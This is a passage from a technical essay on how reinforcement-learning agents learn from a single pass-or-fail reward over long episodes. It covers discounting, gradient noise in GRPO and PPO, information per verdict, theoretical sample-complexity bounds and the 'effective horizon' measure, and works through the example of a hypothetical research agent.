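Arumugam and colleagues repeated the original experiment on random environments with ten situations and two actions. The task's γ was 0.99, and the agents estimated each environment from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short random episodes. Intermediate values of γ_p gave the best results, and the best value rose with more data. Overfitting in statistics follows the same pattern, in that a simple model predicts better than a complex one until there is enough data for the complex one.

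In these environments every action brings a reward, so a short-sighted agent can still learn from the rewards close to each action. When the only reward comes after 2,000 turns, lowering γ to 0.9 removes the signal from almost every turn, so the simplified problem is not a close substitute for the original.

Noise can also destabilise learning when the agent has no explicit model of its environment. Tessler and Mannor trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop with the TD3 algorithm, using 1,000-step episodes and a range of discount factors. They judged every agent by its undiscounted total reward. Performance peaked near γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 steps by the 1/(1 − γ) rule, a tenth of the episode. Agents trained with lower values were too short-sighted. Training became unstable and scores fell at higher values, even though these matched the undiscounted objective better.

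The remedy was to leave γ low and learn a substitute reward that credits actions immediately for their later effects. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400. It did not fix the instability at higher values of γ, but it shows that an agent with a low γ can still act far-sightedly if the immediate reward already reflects distant consequences.

### When episodes outgrow the horizon

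Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, studied what happens when episodes are longer than 1/(1 − γ). Their agent adjusts a search program that solves OneMax, a puzzle in which the program must find a hidden string of bits using only the number of correct bits as a guide. At each step the agent chooses how many new candidates the program tries. Its reward is the progress made minus the number of candidates tested.

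With γ at 0.99, and thus a horizon of 100 steps, an agent trained with DDQN, a method that learns the value of each action, matched a rule derived from theory on strings of 50 bits. Episodes there last about 67 steps under that rule. On strings of 100 bits, where they last about 150 steps, the agent was 8% worse. The gap grew with longer strings, and raising γ to 1 closed it. The table shows the average number of candidates tested per bit, so lower is better:

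| Bits | Rule from theory | DDQN, γ = 0.99 | DDQN, γ = 1 | DDQN, γ = 0.99, shifted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.48 | 5.43 | 4.93 | 4.92 |
| 100 | 5.93 | 6.44 | 5.50 | 5.44 |
| 200 | 6.24 | 7.05 | 5.86 | 5.72 |
| 300 | 6.30 | 8.62 | 6.03 | 5.99 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that performance suffers when the horizon doesn't cover the episode, but the results in the last column complicate this explanation. There the team kept γ at 0.99, and so the same 100-step horizon, but subtracted an amount from every reward, which makes untried actions look better by comparison and so encourages exploration. This agent did as well as the undiscounted one at every size. The short horizon therefore seems to have hurt mainly when combined with too little exploration, in a task where rewards arrive at every step.

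PPO gained much less from a higher γ. With the original reward on 100 bits, it needed 6.67 candidates per bit at γ = 0.99 and 6.64 at γ = 1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the small gain to noise. Under a fixed policy, the variance of the return among episodes of the same length stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew rapidly with length at γ = 1. Lowering λ did not help.

OpenAI managed this trade-off while training OpenAI Five, its 2018 Dota 2 system, by gradually raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 per move. This lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds of game time to five minutes and, by the 1/(1 − γ) rule, the horizon from about one minute to about seven. Even at the highest setting, a 45-minute match spans nine half-lives, so its result counted for only about 0.2% of its full value in the opening moves. Rewards during play had to supply most of the training signal for early moves, so the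 system's victories over professional players don't show that PPO can train an agent from a match's result alone.

### Methods with no discount and no critic

Most current training of language models avoids both causes of shortening. Setting γ to 1 is the usual practice, and GRPO also does without a critic and without λ. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the others:

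$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the research agent makes eight attempts and passes two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, no matter how far the token is from the final outcome.

This helps explain why GRPO reached 35.8% in the AIME comparison where ordinary PPO collapsed. If agents trained with GRPO turn out to be short-sighted, the cause must be something else, such as the noise from giving every token in an attempt the same advantage.

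A length penalty can bring back one effect of discounting, the preference for finishing early. Developers may want one because long attempts are expensive. If they subtract 0.0002 points per turn, an attempt of 2,000 turns loses 0.4 points. The good dataset, which raises the chance of passing by 30 percentage points, then improves the expected score only if it adds fewer than 1,500 turns. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same pressure in reinforcement learning generally. When each step has a negative reward, every unnecessary step lowers the total.

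Unlike a discount, this penalty doesn't weaken the link between an early decision and the final result. An action on day 1 that raises the chance of passing still gets full credit for it, minus the penalty for any turns it adds. But a penalty can make giving up score better than trying, which a discount cannot do when scores are only 0 or 1. An agent that passes one attempt in four scores 0.25 on average and loses 0.4 to the turn penalty, for a net score of -0.15. Submitting an empty report on the first turn incurs almost no penalty, so training would reward the agent for quitting at once, before it became good enough for the long attempt to score higher than quitting.

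## How much can one verdict teach about thousands of decisions?

A single pass-or-fail verdict gives very little information about any one decision in a long episode. Training has to compare many episodes to find out whether a decision helps, and it needs more of them when the decision has a weaker effect on the result. A decision with a large effect can be learned even if it comes early in the episode, but most small effects are hard to distinguish from random variation in the results, wherever they occur.

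### Counting the episodes

Suppose the research agent passes about half its attempts and, over n episodes, picks one dataset in half and a second dataset in the rest. A verdict of 0 or 1 has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, which gives 0.25 when p is 50%. This variation comes from everything that happens in the episode, including the other 1,999 turns and luck. The pass rate over n/2 episodes has a variance of 0.25/(n/2), or 0.5/n, and the difference between two such rates has a variance of 1/n. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is therefore 1/√n.

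By a common rule of thumb, a difference counts as real once it reaches two standard errors. If the choice changes the pass rate by d, that requires

$$d \ge \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{4}{d^2}$$

| Change in pass rate, d | Episodes needed | Tokens the research agent writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 million |
| 0.1 | 400 | 800 million |
| 0.03 | 4,400 | 9 billion |
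| 0.01 | 40,000 | 80 billion |

The choice of dataset changes the pass rate by 30 percentage points, an effect that can be detected after about 44 episodes. Detecting a one-point effect takes 900 times as many. These estimates are low, because with 4/d² episodes the measured difference reaches two standard errors only about half the time. To reach that threshold 80% of the time takes about twice as many episodes. An agent that already picks one option 90% of the time needs almost three times as many as one that picks both equally often, since it rarely tries the other option.

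The formula does not include the number of turns between the choice and the verdict. Distance matters only when it changes d, the size of the choice's effect, and the effects of many early decisions fade. An agent that picks a poor dataset on day 1 may notice on day 3 and switch. If being able to switch cuts the effect of the first choice from 0.3 to 0.05, detecting that effect takes 1,600 episodes instead of 44. When the agent can't switch, the effect stays large and the choice remains easy to learn.

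Zhang calls a situation a "bifurcation point" if the agent's action, such as choosing a debugging strategy, has an unusually large effect on the outcome. These points may be a small fraction of an agent's decisions yet account for much of the variation in its results. A terminal reward can teach the agent to handle them well while barely changing how it makes hundreds of minor decisions, early and late in the episode.

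The number of decisions that can have a large effect is also limited. If an agent makes independent two-way choices at random and passes half the time, a choice with effect d accounts for d² of the variance in the verdict, and these shares can't add up to more than 1. So at most 11 choices can each have an effect of 0.3. If 20 choices matter equally, 80 episodes may be enough to detect each one. If all 2,000 turns matter equally, no choice can change the pass rate by more than about 0.022, and detecting each one takes at least 8,000 episodes. A two-week project that depends on a few large decisions is therefore far easier to learn from than one that depends on steady small gains.

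A training algorithm adjusts the probability of every action after each batch of episodes, even when the action's estimated effect is smaller than two standard errors. If 2,000 choices had no effect, about 100 of them would still appear helpful or harmful at the two-standard-error level, and training would reinforce or discourage them because of noise. Later batches cancel some of these mistakes.

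The calculation also assumes that the same choice recurs in every episode. This holds for the first turn because every attempt at a task starts from the same situation. By day 10, the attempts have diverged, and the model can pool their verdicts only if it treats similar situations alike. In this respect, early decisions are easier to learn from than late ones.

### How noise reaches the model's parameters

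The 4/d² calculation assumes that each choice has its own separate tally, but a language model uses the same parameters to produce all its tokens. Noise from the other 1,999 turns therefore also disturbs the parameters that determine the choice of dataset.

With one reward at the end, the gradient estimate from a single episode is the reward multiplied by a sum of directions, one for each action. The directions themselves average zero and are uncorrelated, so their sum behaves like a random walk. After T actions, its variance is about T times that of a single direction, and its typical length is about √T times as great. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) concludes from this that the variance of the policy gradient grows nearly linearly with T if the final return correlates only weakly with individual actions. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026)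 points out that the final reward then amplifies this accumulated noise.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, turn this argument into an upper limit. They measure noise with the noise scale ν (nu), which is the variance of the gradient estimate from one episode divided by the squared length of its average. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\nu \le \frac{CH}{\lVert g \rVert^2} - 1$$

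Here H is the number of actions, C is an upper bound on the average squared size of one action's direction, and g is the true gradient. If C and the length of g don't change with H, the limit grows in proportion to H. If g shrinks as episodes get longer, the limit grows faster.

The noise scale, ν, is roughly the number of episodes at which the noise in an averaged update is as large as the signal. If ν is 4,000, an unbiased update from 4,000 episodes has an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. An update from 40 episodes has a similarity of about 0.1.

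Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise scale, ν, in two simulated control tasks, giving the whole reward at the end of each episode. When they lengthened episodes 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, ν rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum, where the agent swings a pendulum upright, and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah, where it makes a two-legged robot run. These 41-fold and 28-fold increases are close to the proportional growth of the limit. The type of task also mattered a great deal, since ν was 4 to 11 times as large in HalfCheetah as in Pendulum at the same episode length.

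Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated the cost of spreading credit too widely. Their agent labelled a random handwritten digit at every step and immediately received 1 for a correct label or 0 for a wrong one. No label affected any later digit, so the ideal method would credit each reward to one action only. They instead used the discount factor to spread each reward over roughly the last h actions, with h between 1 and 256. In theory, the variance of the gradient is then approximately

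$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

The first term, Σ, is noise inherent in the task. The second term comes from crediting actions that had nothing to do with the reward, and it disappears at h = 1. For large h, the formula is close to a straight line with a positive intercept. The number of labels the agent needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed such a line, though less closely at short horizons and for large models. Compensating for higher variance requires proportionally more episodes per update.

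The experiment measures this one difficulty in isolation, but it leaves out most of what makes a two-week project hard. The agent never had to explore, and its actions had no lasting consequences.

### Why length alone does not determine the noise

Two episodes with the same number of turns can produce very different amounts of noise. According to a later passage in Zhang's survey, no universal multiplier based on the horizon alone gives the variance, which depends on how the actions' directions vary together, on the baseline and on the distribution of episodes. This is more accurate than the survey's earlier claim, which is hard to reconcile with it, that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than in single-turn reasoning.

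Much depends on how predictable the model's actions are. In a choice between two tokens with probabilities q and 1 − q, the noise is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.001 when one token has a 99.9% probability. A thousand steps at 99.9% can therefore add less noise than ten at even odds. However, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that unlikely actions can produce disproportionately large gradients.

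The baseline can have an equally large effect. If an agent passes 90% of its attempts, the average squared weight on its actions is 0.9 without a baseline. Subtracting the average pass rate reduces this to 0.09, a tenfold drop with no change in episode length.

The pass rate can matter most. *h1* (2025) analyses tasks in which every step must succeed. When success over the remaining steps is rare, the signal-to-noise ratio for learning one step is proportional to the expected number of passes, which is the number of episodes multiplied by the probability that the whole chain succeeds. An agent that gets each of 2,000 steps right 99.9% of the time passes about 14% of its attempts, so 1,000 attempts yield about 135 passes. At 99% per step, it passes about two attempts in a billion, which is too few to learn from, even though the episodes are the same length.

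*From Outcomes to Actions* also warns that the variance of the final return after a given action can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can't happen with a pass-or-fail score, whose variance never exceeds 0.25. The danger there is that almost every attempt fails, so the variance falls towards zero and there are few successes to compare with the failures.

Longer tasks can also make training harder for methods that avoid summing over actions. Evolution strategies randomly change a model's parameters and score each changed version over a whole episode, so their estimates don't include a sum that gains a term with every action. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which applies this approach to language-model agents, acknowledges that returns on longer tasks may become sparser or distinguish less well between good and bad versions.

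### Bits per episode

Information theory offers another way to estimate how much an agent can learn from a verdict. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent passes with probability p, the average information in its verdict is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail verdict provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when the pass rate is 50%. An agent that almost always fails learns little from another failure, and it passes too rarely to make up for that.

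Supervised learning, by contrast, shows the model the right answer. This provides −log₂ p bits if the model gave that answer a probability of p, so the least likely answers are the most informative. The table compares the two methods. Its last column gives the share of eight-attempt GRPO groups in which every attempt has the same result, which makes all advantages zero.

| Pass rate | Bits from a verdict | Bits from seeing the answer | Groups with no signal |
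| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 2 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 | 99% |

Suppose a model's pass rate has to rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2. If each tenfold improvement takes a similar amount of computing, most of the computing is done while the pass rate is so low that verdicts contain almost no information. Updates are also erratic at that stage, because most batches contain no passes and occasionally a batch contains a single pass that dominates the update. This is a strong reason to begin reinforcement learning with a model that already succeeds sometimes, and to make its tasks harder as it improves.

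*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post about 60 small training runs, describes a learner that has to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The learner needs about one episode if it is shown the answer, but on the order of N episodes if it is told only "right" or "wrong". If the verdict were "too high" or "too low", the learner could halve the range each time and find a number between 1 and 1,000 in about ten guesses. Both kinds of verdict have two possible values, but a "wrong" that was nearly certain in advance rules out very little.

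Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information a model receives per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token can provide at most about 16 bits, because the vocabulary has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of training, when the model can already predict much of the text. In reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens and receive at most one bit at the end, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token.

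The figure is lower still for agents. Ord uses software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens per attempt, so a pass-or-fail score would provide less than one bit per million tokens. The research agent, which passes a quarter of its attempts, gets 0.81 bits for 2 million tokens. By Ord's estimate for pretraining, 2 million tokens of ordinary text would provide about 6 million bits.

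Ord also cites the software engineer Steve Newman's remark that an agent trained on month-long projects would learn slowly, at only one bit per month.

Only a small part of that bit is about any one decision. If the agent makes a two-way choice at random and the pass rate is 50%, the verdict provides about 0.72d² bits about that choice, where d is the choice's effect on the probability of passing. That is 0.07 bits for an effect of 0.3, and 0.00007 bits for an effect of 0.01. The rest of the bit reflects the other decisions and luck.

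### Why a few bits can be enough

These numbers are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and as Ord also points out, they don't measure how useful the information is. A model may fail to absorb much of the information in pretraining text, and some of that information has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. By contrast, whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task.

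A score with more than two possible values can provide more than one bit of information. If the check on the research agent's findings has 100 separate parts, the agent can receive credit for the 60 it gets right. Ord observes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Partial credit can distinguish a nearly successful attempt from a hopeless one, but it still comes at the end, so it doesn't identify which decisions earned it.

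Newman's figure of one bit per month applies to a single copy of the agent, but developers can run many copies at once. At a pass rate of 25%, 10,000 parallel attempts would provide up to 8,100 bits in the same two weeks and would be enough to detect a decision with an effect of about 0.02. Running the attempts in parallel saves time but not money, since together they would still require 20 billion tokens.

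Wei and colleagues saw larger batches help agents that run terminal commands in episodes of up to 64 turns. They compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic to reduce noise. With 128 or 512 episodes per update, GRPO scored up to 5.9 percentage points lower than PPO. With 2,048, the two finished within 0.6 points. Each version was trained only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the pattern fits the theory that more episodes can make up for a noisy signal. Generating episodes took about 80% of GRPO's computing time.

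A training run can also accumulate many verdicts. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the total at no more than 320,000 bits in an experiment with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. LoRA freezes a model and trains a small add-on. Training the smallest standard add-on, which had 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the full 8-billion-parameter model. The company had predicted this result from the small amount of information in the rewards. The result therefore supports both the claim that reinforcement learning transmits few bits and the reply that few bits may be enough.

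In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, the same space as 26 letters of plain text. The model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.3% before this training to 50.1% after it. A fully trained model in an earlier study averaged 55.2%. A change this small could not contain much new mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

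The information in the rewards may also be more relevant to the task. Pretraining trains a model to predict every word, including many that don't affect whether a task succeeds, while the policy gradient trains it only to succeed. Morris and colleagues argue that repeated sampling strengthens this advantage, because features of an answer that go with a high reward add up across attempts and irrelevant features cancel out. When they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, the model reached 83% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 91% through reinforcement learning.

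This reply is convincing when the pretrained model is already close to the desired behaviour. It gives much less reason to expect reinforcement learning to build a complex skill from nothing, because that could take far more bits than the rewards provide. The pretraining data for the model that Morris and colleagues used may also have included similar problems. *Tina* (2025), which describes LoRA training of small reasoning models, proposes that such training mainly teaches a model to present what it knows as effective reasoning. In the paper's training logs, accuracy peaked just before the format of the answers shifted.

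None of these experiments tested long-range planning. Most of the evidence for small updates comes from mathematics answers of a few thousand tokens, where no decision has consequences days later. Ord's estimates only put an upper limit on how fast a model could learn planning from verdicts alone, so they don't show that agents fail to learn it.

Suppose the research agent can already draw up a sound two-week plan but does so in only 10% of its attempts, and planning raises its pass rate from 40% to 60%. Planning is then a single choice with a 20-percentage-point effect, which about 270 episodes are enough to detect. Training could make the agent plan routinely with a small change to the model, much as it seems to do with mathematical reasoning. If the same gain instead required the agent to learn 20 separate planning skills worth one percentage point each, detecting each skill's effect would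 take about 40,000 episodes. If the agent never planned, no number of verdicts would show that planning helps.

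## Does theory say that longer episodes are harder to learn from?

The difficulty of learning depends less on the length of episodes than on how much the agent can learn from one episode about the others. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with their length, but in tasks that keep returning to the same few situations, that number can stay nearly constant.

### A combination lock

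Suppose a lock has T switches with A positions each, and only one combination opens it. The learner sets the switches one after another and finds out at the end whether the lock has opened. There are A^T possible combinations, and a failed attempt rules out only one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in tasks like this a learner needs about A^T/2 episodes for an even chance of finding the solution. That is 512 episodes for 10 two-position switches and 524,288 for 20. If all 2,000 of the research agent's turns were switches like these, the number of episodes would have more than 600 digits.

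The delay before the reward doesn't make the lock hard. Suppose the lock still gives a single score at the end, but that score counts the correct switches before the first wrong one. Each failed attempt now reveals at least one more correct position, so the 10-switch lock opens by the 11th attempt and the 20-switch lock by the 21st.

The exponential result also assumes that the learner has no information about which settings are likely, but a language model starts with a good deal of relevant knowledge. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a lower bound that accounts for this knowledge through a number C, which measures how much more likely the ideal policy is than the starting model to produce the same complete answer. In the worst case, an algorithm that receives only final scores must check on the order of C answers. For T two-way choices, C can range from 1 to 2^T.

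An agent that passes one attempt in four is near the bottom of that range. Leaving luck aside, a policy could pass every time by reproducing the agent's current successes in the same proportions, each four times as likely, so C would be 4. For an agent that passes one attempt in a billion, C would be a billion. Developers can also avoid the exponential training requirement by training on gradually longer chains, as *h1* proves for tasks in which every step must succeed.

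### Tasks in which length costs almost nothing

In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that longer episodes are harder to learn from even in small, well-behaved tasks. They expected the number of episodes needed for learning to grow at least in proportion to the episode length T. To compare lengths fairly, they scaled rewards so that the total per episode never exceeds 1, whatever the length.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, refuted the conjecture. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, their algorithm needs at most

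$$\frac{|S|^5 |A|^4 (\log T)^3}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes. Here |S| and |A| are again the numbers of situations and actions, and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. Lengthening episodes from 20 steps to 2,000 multiplies this limit by about 16, where the conjecture implied a factor of 100. Going on to 200,000 steps multiplies it by only about 4 more.

A maze shows why this is possible. If it has 20 rooms with four doors each, the algorithm has only 80 combinations of room and door to learn about. A walk of 2,000 steps goes through many of them repeatedly, so a longer episode also provides more data. The algorithm stores where each door led and what reward followed. It combines these records to simulate walks for policies it has never run, and returns to the real maze only when the stored data would probably run out during a simulation.

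The proof assumes that the situations are few and recognisable, that a door leads to the same places at step 1,995 as at step 5, and that the agent sees the reward for each step. The combination lock violates the first assumption. If the learner sees only its own settings so far, every partial setting is a new situation. A 10-switch lock then has 2,047 situations, and each extra switch roughly doubles that number. A limit that is polynomial in |S| is therefore exponential in T, so the two theorems are consistent.

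Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed even the logarithm. They count regret, the total reward an agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors that don't involve T, their limit is

$$\sqrt{|S||A|K} + |S|^8|A|^3$$

The first term is the same as for single-step tasks, so in the long run, million-step episodes need be no harder to learn from than single-step ones. But the second term is about 1.6 trillion for the 20-room maze. An agent can lose at most 1 point per episode, so the guarantee is uninformative until the agent has played roughly 1.6 trillion episodes. The actual loss may be far lower, because the formula is only the upper limit that the proof can establish.

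The assumption that the rules stay the same throughout an episode also matters. Zhou and colleagues note that if the rules can change from step to step, there is more to learn in longer episodes, and some dependence on length is generally unavoidable.

### One score at the end or one at every step

The research agent gets a single reward, at the end of the episode. Theorists compare such outcome rewards with process rewards, which score each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies a learner that has a fixed set of recorded episodes, each labelled only with its total reward. The method fits a reward function for single steps whose sums match the recorded totals, then passes the estimated rewards to any algorithm that needs a score for every step. The extra error from this estimation shrinks as the data grow, and it rises with episode length T only as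 T to the power 1.5.

The method works because different episodes pass through the same situations. If many episodes share a situation halfway through, the data combine various first halves with various second halves, so a wrong estimate for one first half shows up as errors in the totals.

The recorded data must therefore include, often enough, the situations a good policy would reach and the actions it would take there, but no single episode has to follow the policy's whole path. With 10 two-way choices made at random, each correct choice occurs in half the episodes, while the complete correct sequence occurs in one out of 1,024. If episodes had to cover whole sequences, the number of episodes needed would grow exponentially with the number of choices.

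In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result for agents that collect their own data. If the situations that policies can reach are well covered, their limit for outcome rewards is about T times the limit for a comparable algorithm with process rewards. They call the two kinds of feedback "almost" statistically equivalent.

Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that an extra factor of T is also unavoidable for recorded data. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the aim is to maximise their sum. A learner that sees only this sum needs on the order of T⁴/ε² episodes in the worst case, while the known lower bound for a learner that sees each step's reward is T³/ε². Their hardest example has two actions per step and deterministic transitions, so the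 extra factor comes entirely from seeing only the sum of the T rewards.

"Almost equivalent" rules out an exponential gap but still allows a factor of T, which would be 2,000 for the research agent. If the permitted shortfall is a fixed share of the maximum score, T⁴ becomes T². The rule that an effect of size d takes about 4/d² episodes to detect also gives T² growth. When a fixed share of the score depends on T equally important choices, each choice has an effect proportional to 1/T, so the number of episodes needed to detect it is proportional to T².

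In other tasks, the gap between process and outcome rewards is exponential. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which d numbers describe the reward. An agent can learn them in about d²/ε² episodes with process rewards, but needs exponentially many in d with outcome rewards, because the problem becomes as hard as a search in which nearly all actions earn the same score. Episode length can't cause this gap, since every episode has two steps.

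Ren and Xie find a gap that does grow with length. In their "all-success" tasks, each step either succeeds or fails, and the episode scores 1 only if every step succeeds. This is like the combination lock, except that the learner works from recorded episodes. With 20 two-way choices, the learner needs at least 262,144 episodes to guarantee an expected pass rate within 12.5 percentage points of the best. If each choice were marked right or wrong, a single random episode would reveal the whole solution. Coverage of single steps is good, since every correct choice is common in the data, but the equivalence fails because the score is the product of the steps' results rather than their sum.

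### Which case does a research project resemble?

A two-week research project doesn't clearly meet the conditions for near equivalence. Jia and colleagues point out that a language model's situation is usually the entire text so far. Two attempts that differ in one early word never reach the same situation again, so covering every situation means covering whole attempts. Some of the benefit returns if the network treats similar situations alike. An agent that starts each session with only a few files from earlier ones, as in Carlini's compiler project, should come closer to meeting the condition, although the theorems don't quantify how close.

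The project also resembles an all-success task, because a single bad decision can make the verdict a fail. If twenty two-way decisions all had to be right, an agent that made them at random would pass about once in a million attempts. The research agent passes one attempt in four, so it would already be getting each decision right about 93% of the time. Real projects are also easier than this, because an agent can notice a bad choice and change it.

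A real project is probably closest to an all-success task with some room for recovery, attempted by an agent that gets most steps right. The number of episodes needed to learn such a task is uncertain, because the theorems describe the worst task in each class and a real project may be far easier.

### How GORP measures the depth of search

Worst-case limits don't explain why standard algorithms such as PPO, which explore largely at random, master some games with long episodes and fail at others. Laidlaw and colleagues approached this question through a deliberately simple algorithm called GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy. It is meant for deterministic tasks, in which the same actions always have the same results, and it has two settings, k and m. It chooses the action for each step in turn:

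1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes. In each one it repeats the actions it has already settled on, plays the sequence, and then acts at random until the end.
3. It averages the total rewards of those m episodes.
4. It settles on the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and moves on to the next step.

With A actions per step there are A^k sequences, so GORP plays A^k × m episodes for each of the T steps. Each episode has T steps, which makes T²A^k m steps in all. The search-depth measure H, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the "effective horizon", combines the two settings into one exponent:

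$$H = k + \log_A m, \qquad \text{total steps} = T^2 A^H$$

The values of k and m are chosen to minimize H while still giving GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The number of steps GORP needs grows exponentially with H but only quadratically with T. If a game has 4 actions and lasts 100 steps, and GORP can solve it with k = 1 and m = 64, then H is 1 + 3 = 4 and GORP needs 2.56 million steps. The worst-case formula gives a 62-digit number for the same game.

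A task needs a higher k when the best action does not have the highest average return under random play. Suppose one action always earns 0.5 points, and another earns 1 point if the agent then picks the right one of four options, and nothing otherwise. The second action averages only 0.25 under random play, so GORP with k = 1 picks the first. With k = 2, it tries every pair of actions and finds the one that earns 1 point. An agent trained with the policy gradient can also settle on the first action. In the worst case, no k smaller than T is enough. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a task where the agent can either take an immediate reward of 0.75 or earn 1 by following one exact sequence of actions for the whole episode.

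The combination lock is hard for a different reason. A k of 1 is enough in principle, because random play sometimes opens the lock after a correct first switch but never after a wrong one. But with T switches, random play after a correct first switch opens the lock only once in A^(T−1) attempts. GORP therefore needs a huge m to detect the difference, which makes H about as large as T. If the lock instead shows the number of correct switches before the first wrong one, H hardly depends on T.

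*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that k = 1 is enough for every deterministic pass-or-fail task in which different sequences of actions never lead to the same situation. Mathematics problems for language models have this form. An action's value under random play is the probability that a random continuation reaches a correct answer. Always picking the action with the highest value keeps a correct answer within reach, so the only difficulty is estimating these tiny probabilities.

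He et al. built a training method on this idea. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics by 8.2 percentage points compared with existing methods. The method starts from a pretrained model and uses that model's knowledge in its estimates, so it doesn't have to find answers by generating text at random. The theorem also doesn't extend to tasks with an element of chance. In those tasks, an action that passes half the time whatever follows can look better than one that is certain to pass if the next choice is right.

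Late rewards can matter even when H is low. GORP plays every episode to the end, so it uses the final score even with k = 1. The lock that counts correct switches has a small H, although its credit assignment length, as defined by Ni and colleagues, is the full T steps. An older measure, the effective planning window, excludes all rewards beyond a certain number of steps, and this lock would be a worst case under it.

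### When PPO succeeds in 155 environments

To test H, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games, and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, with 3 to 18 possible actions. They used a program to list every situation that can occur in each environment, tens of millions in some cases, so that they could calculate the exact value of every action under both random and optimal play.

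They then checked whether an agent could play optimally by always taking the action with the highest value under random play, which is what GORP does with k = 1 and accurate estimates. Separately, they gave PPO 5 million steps to find an optimal policy.

| Is the best action under random play always optimal? | PPO succeeds | PPO fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| No | 15 | 36 | 51 |
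| Total | 95 | 60 | 155 |

The simple rule is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, or about two-thirds, and in 84% of the 95 that PPO solves. PPO succeeds in 77% of the environments where the rule works and in 29% of the others. In the 15 environments that PPO solves but where the rule fails, a few steps of exhaustive look-ahead followed by random play are also enough.

H also predicts how long training takes. Among environments that PPO solved, the H-based estimate had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The worst-case formula, which depends only on T and A, had a correlation of 0.24. The results of DQN, another standard algorithm, predicted PPO's results slightly less well than the H-based estimate did, at 0.77. The H-based estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 31, and the worst-case estimate by a factor of 72 billion.

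In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, for example, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁵ steps, but both PPO and DQN solve the game in under 1.5 million.

These environments are much simpler than research projects, and their longest episodes have a tenth as many steps as the research agent has turns. Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't calculate H for seven full-length Atari games, so they compared the algorithms' scores instead. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. H also doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to reuse in one situation what worked in a similar one, which is a large part of what language models contribute to a task.

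GORP can also finish its episodes with a pretrained policy instead of random play. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in 82 of the environments to predict how much PPO gains from a good starting policy. This version is closer to language model training, because a pretrained agent following its usual policy will pass far more often than one that types at random. The same task can therefore have a high H for an untrained model and a low H for a capable one.

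### Adding chance

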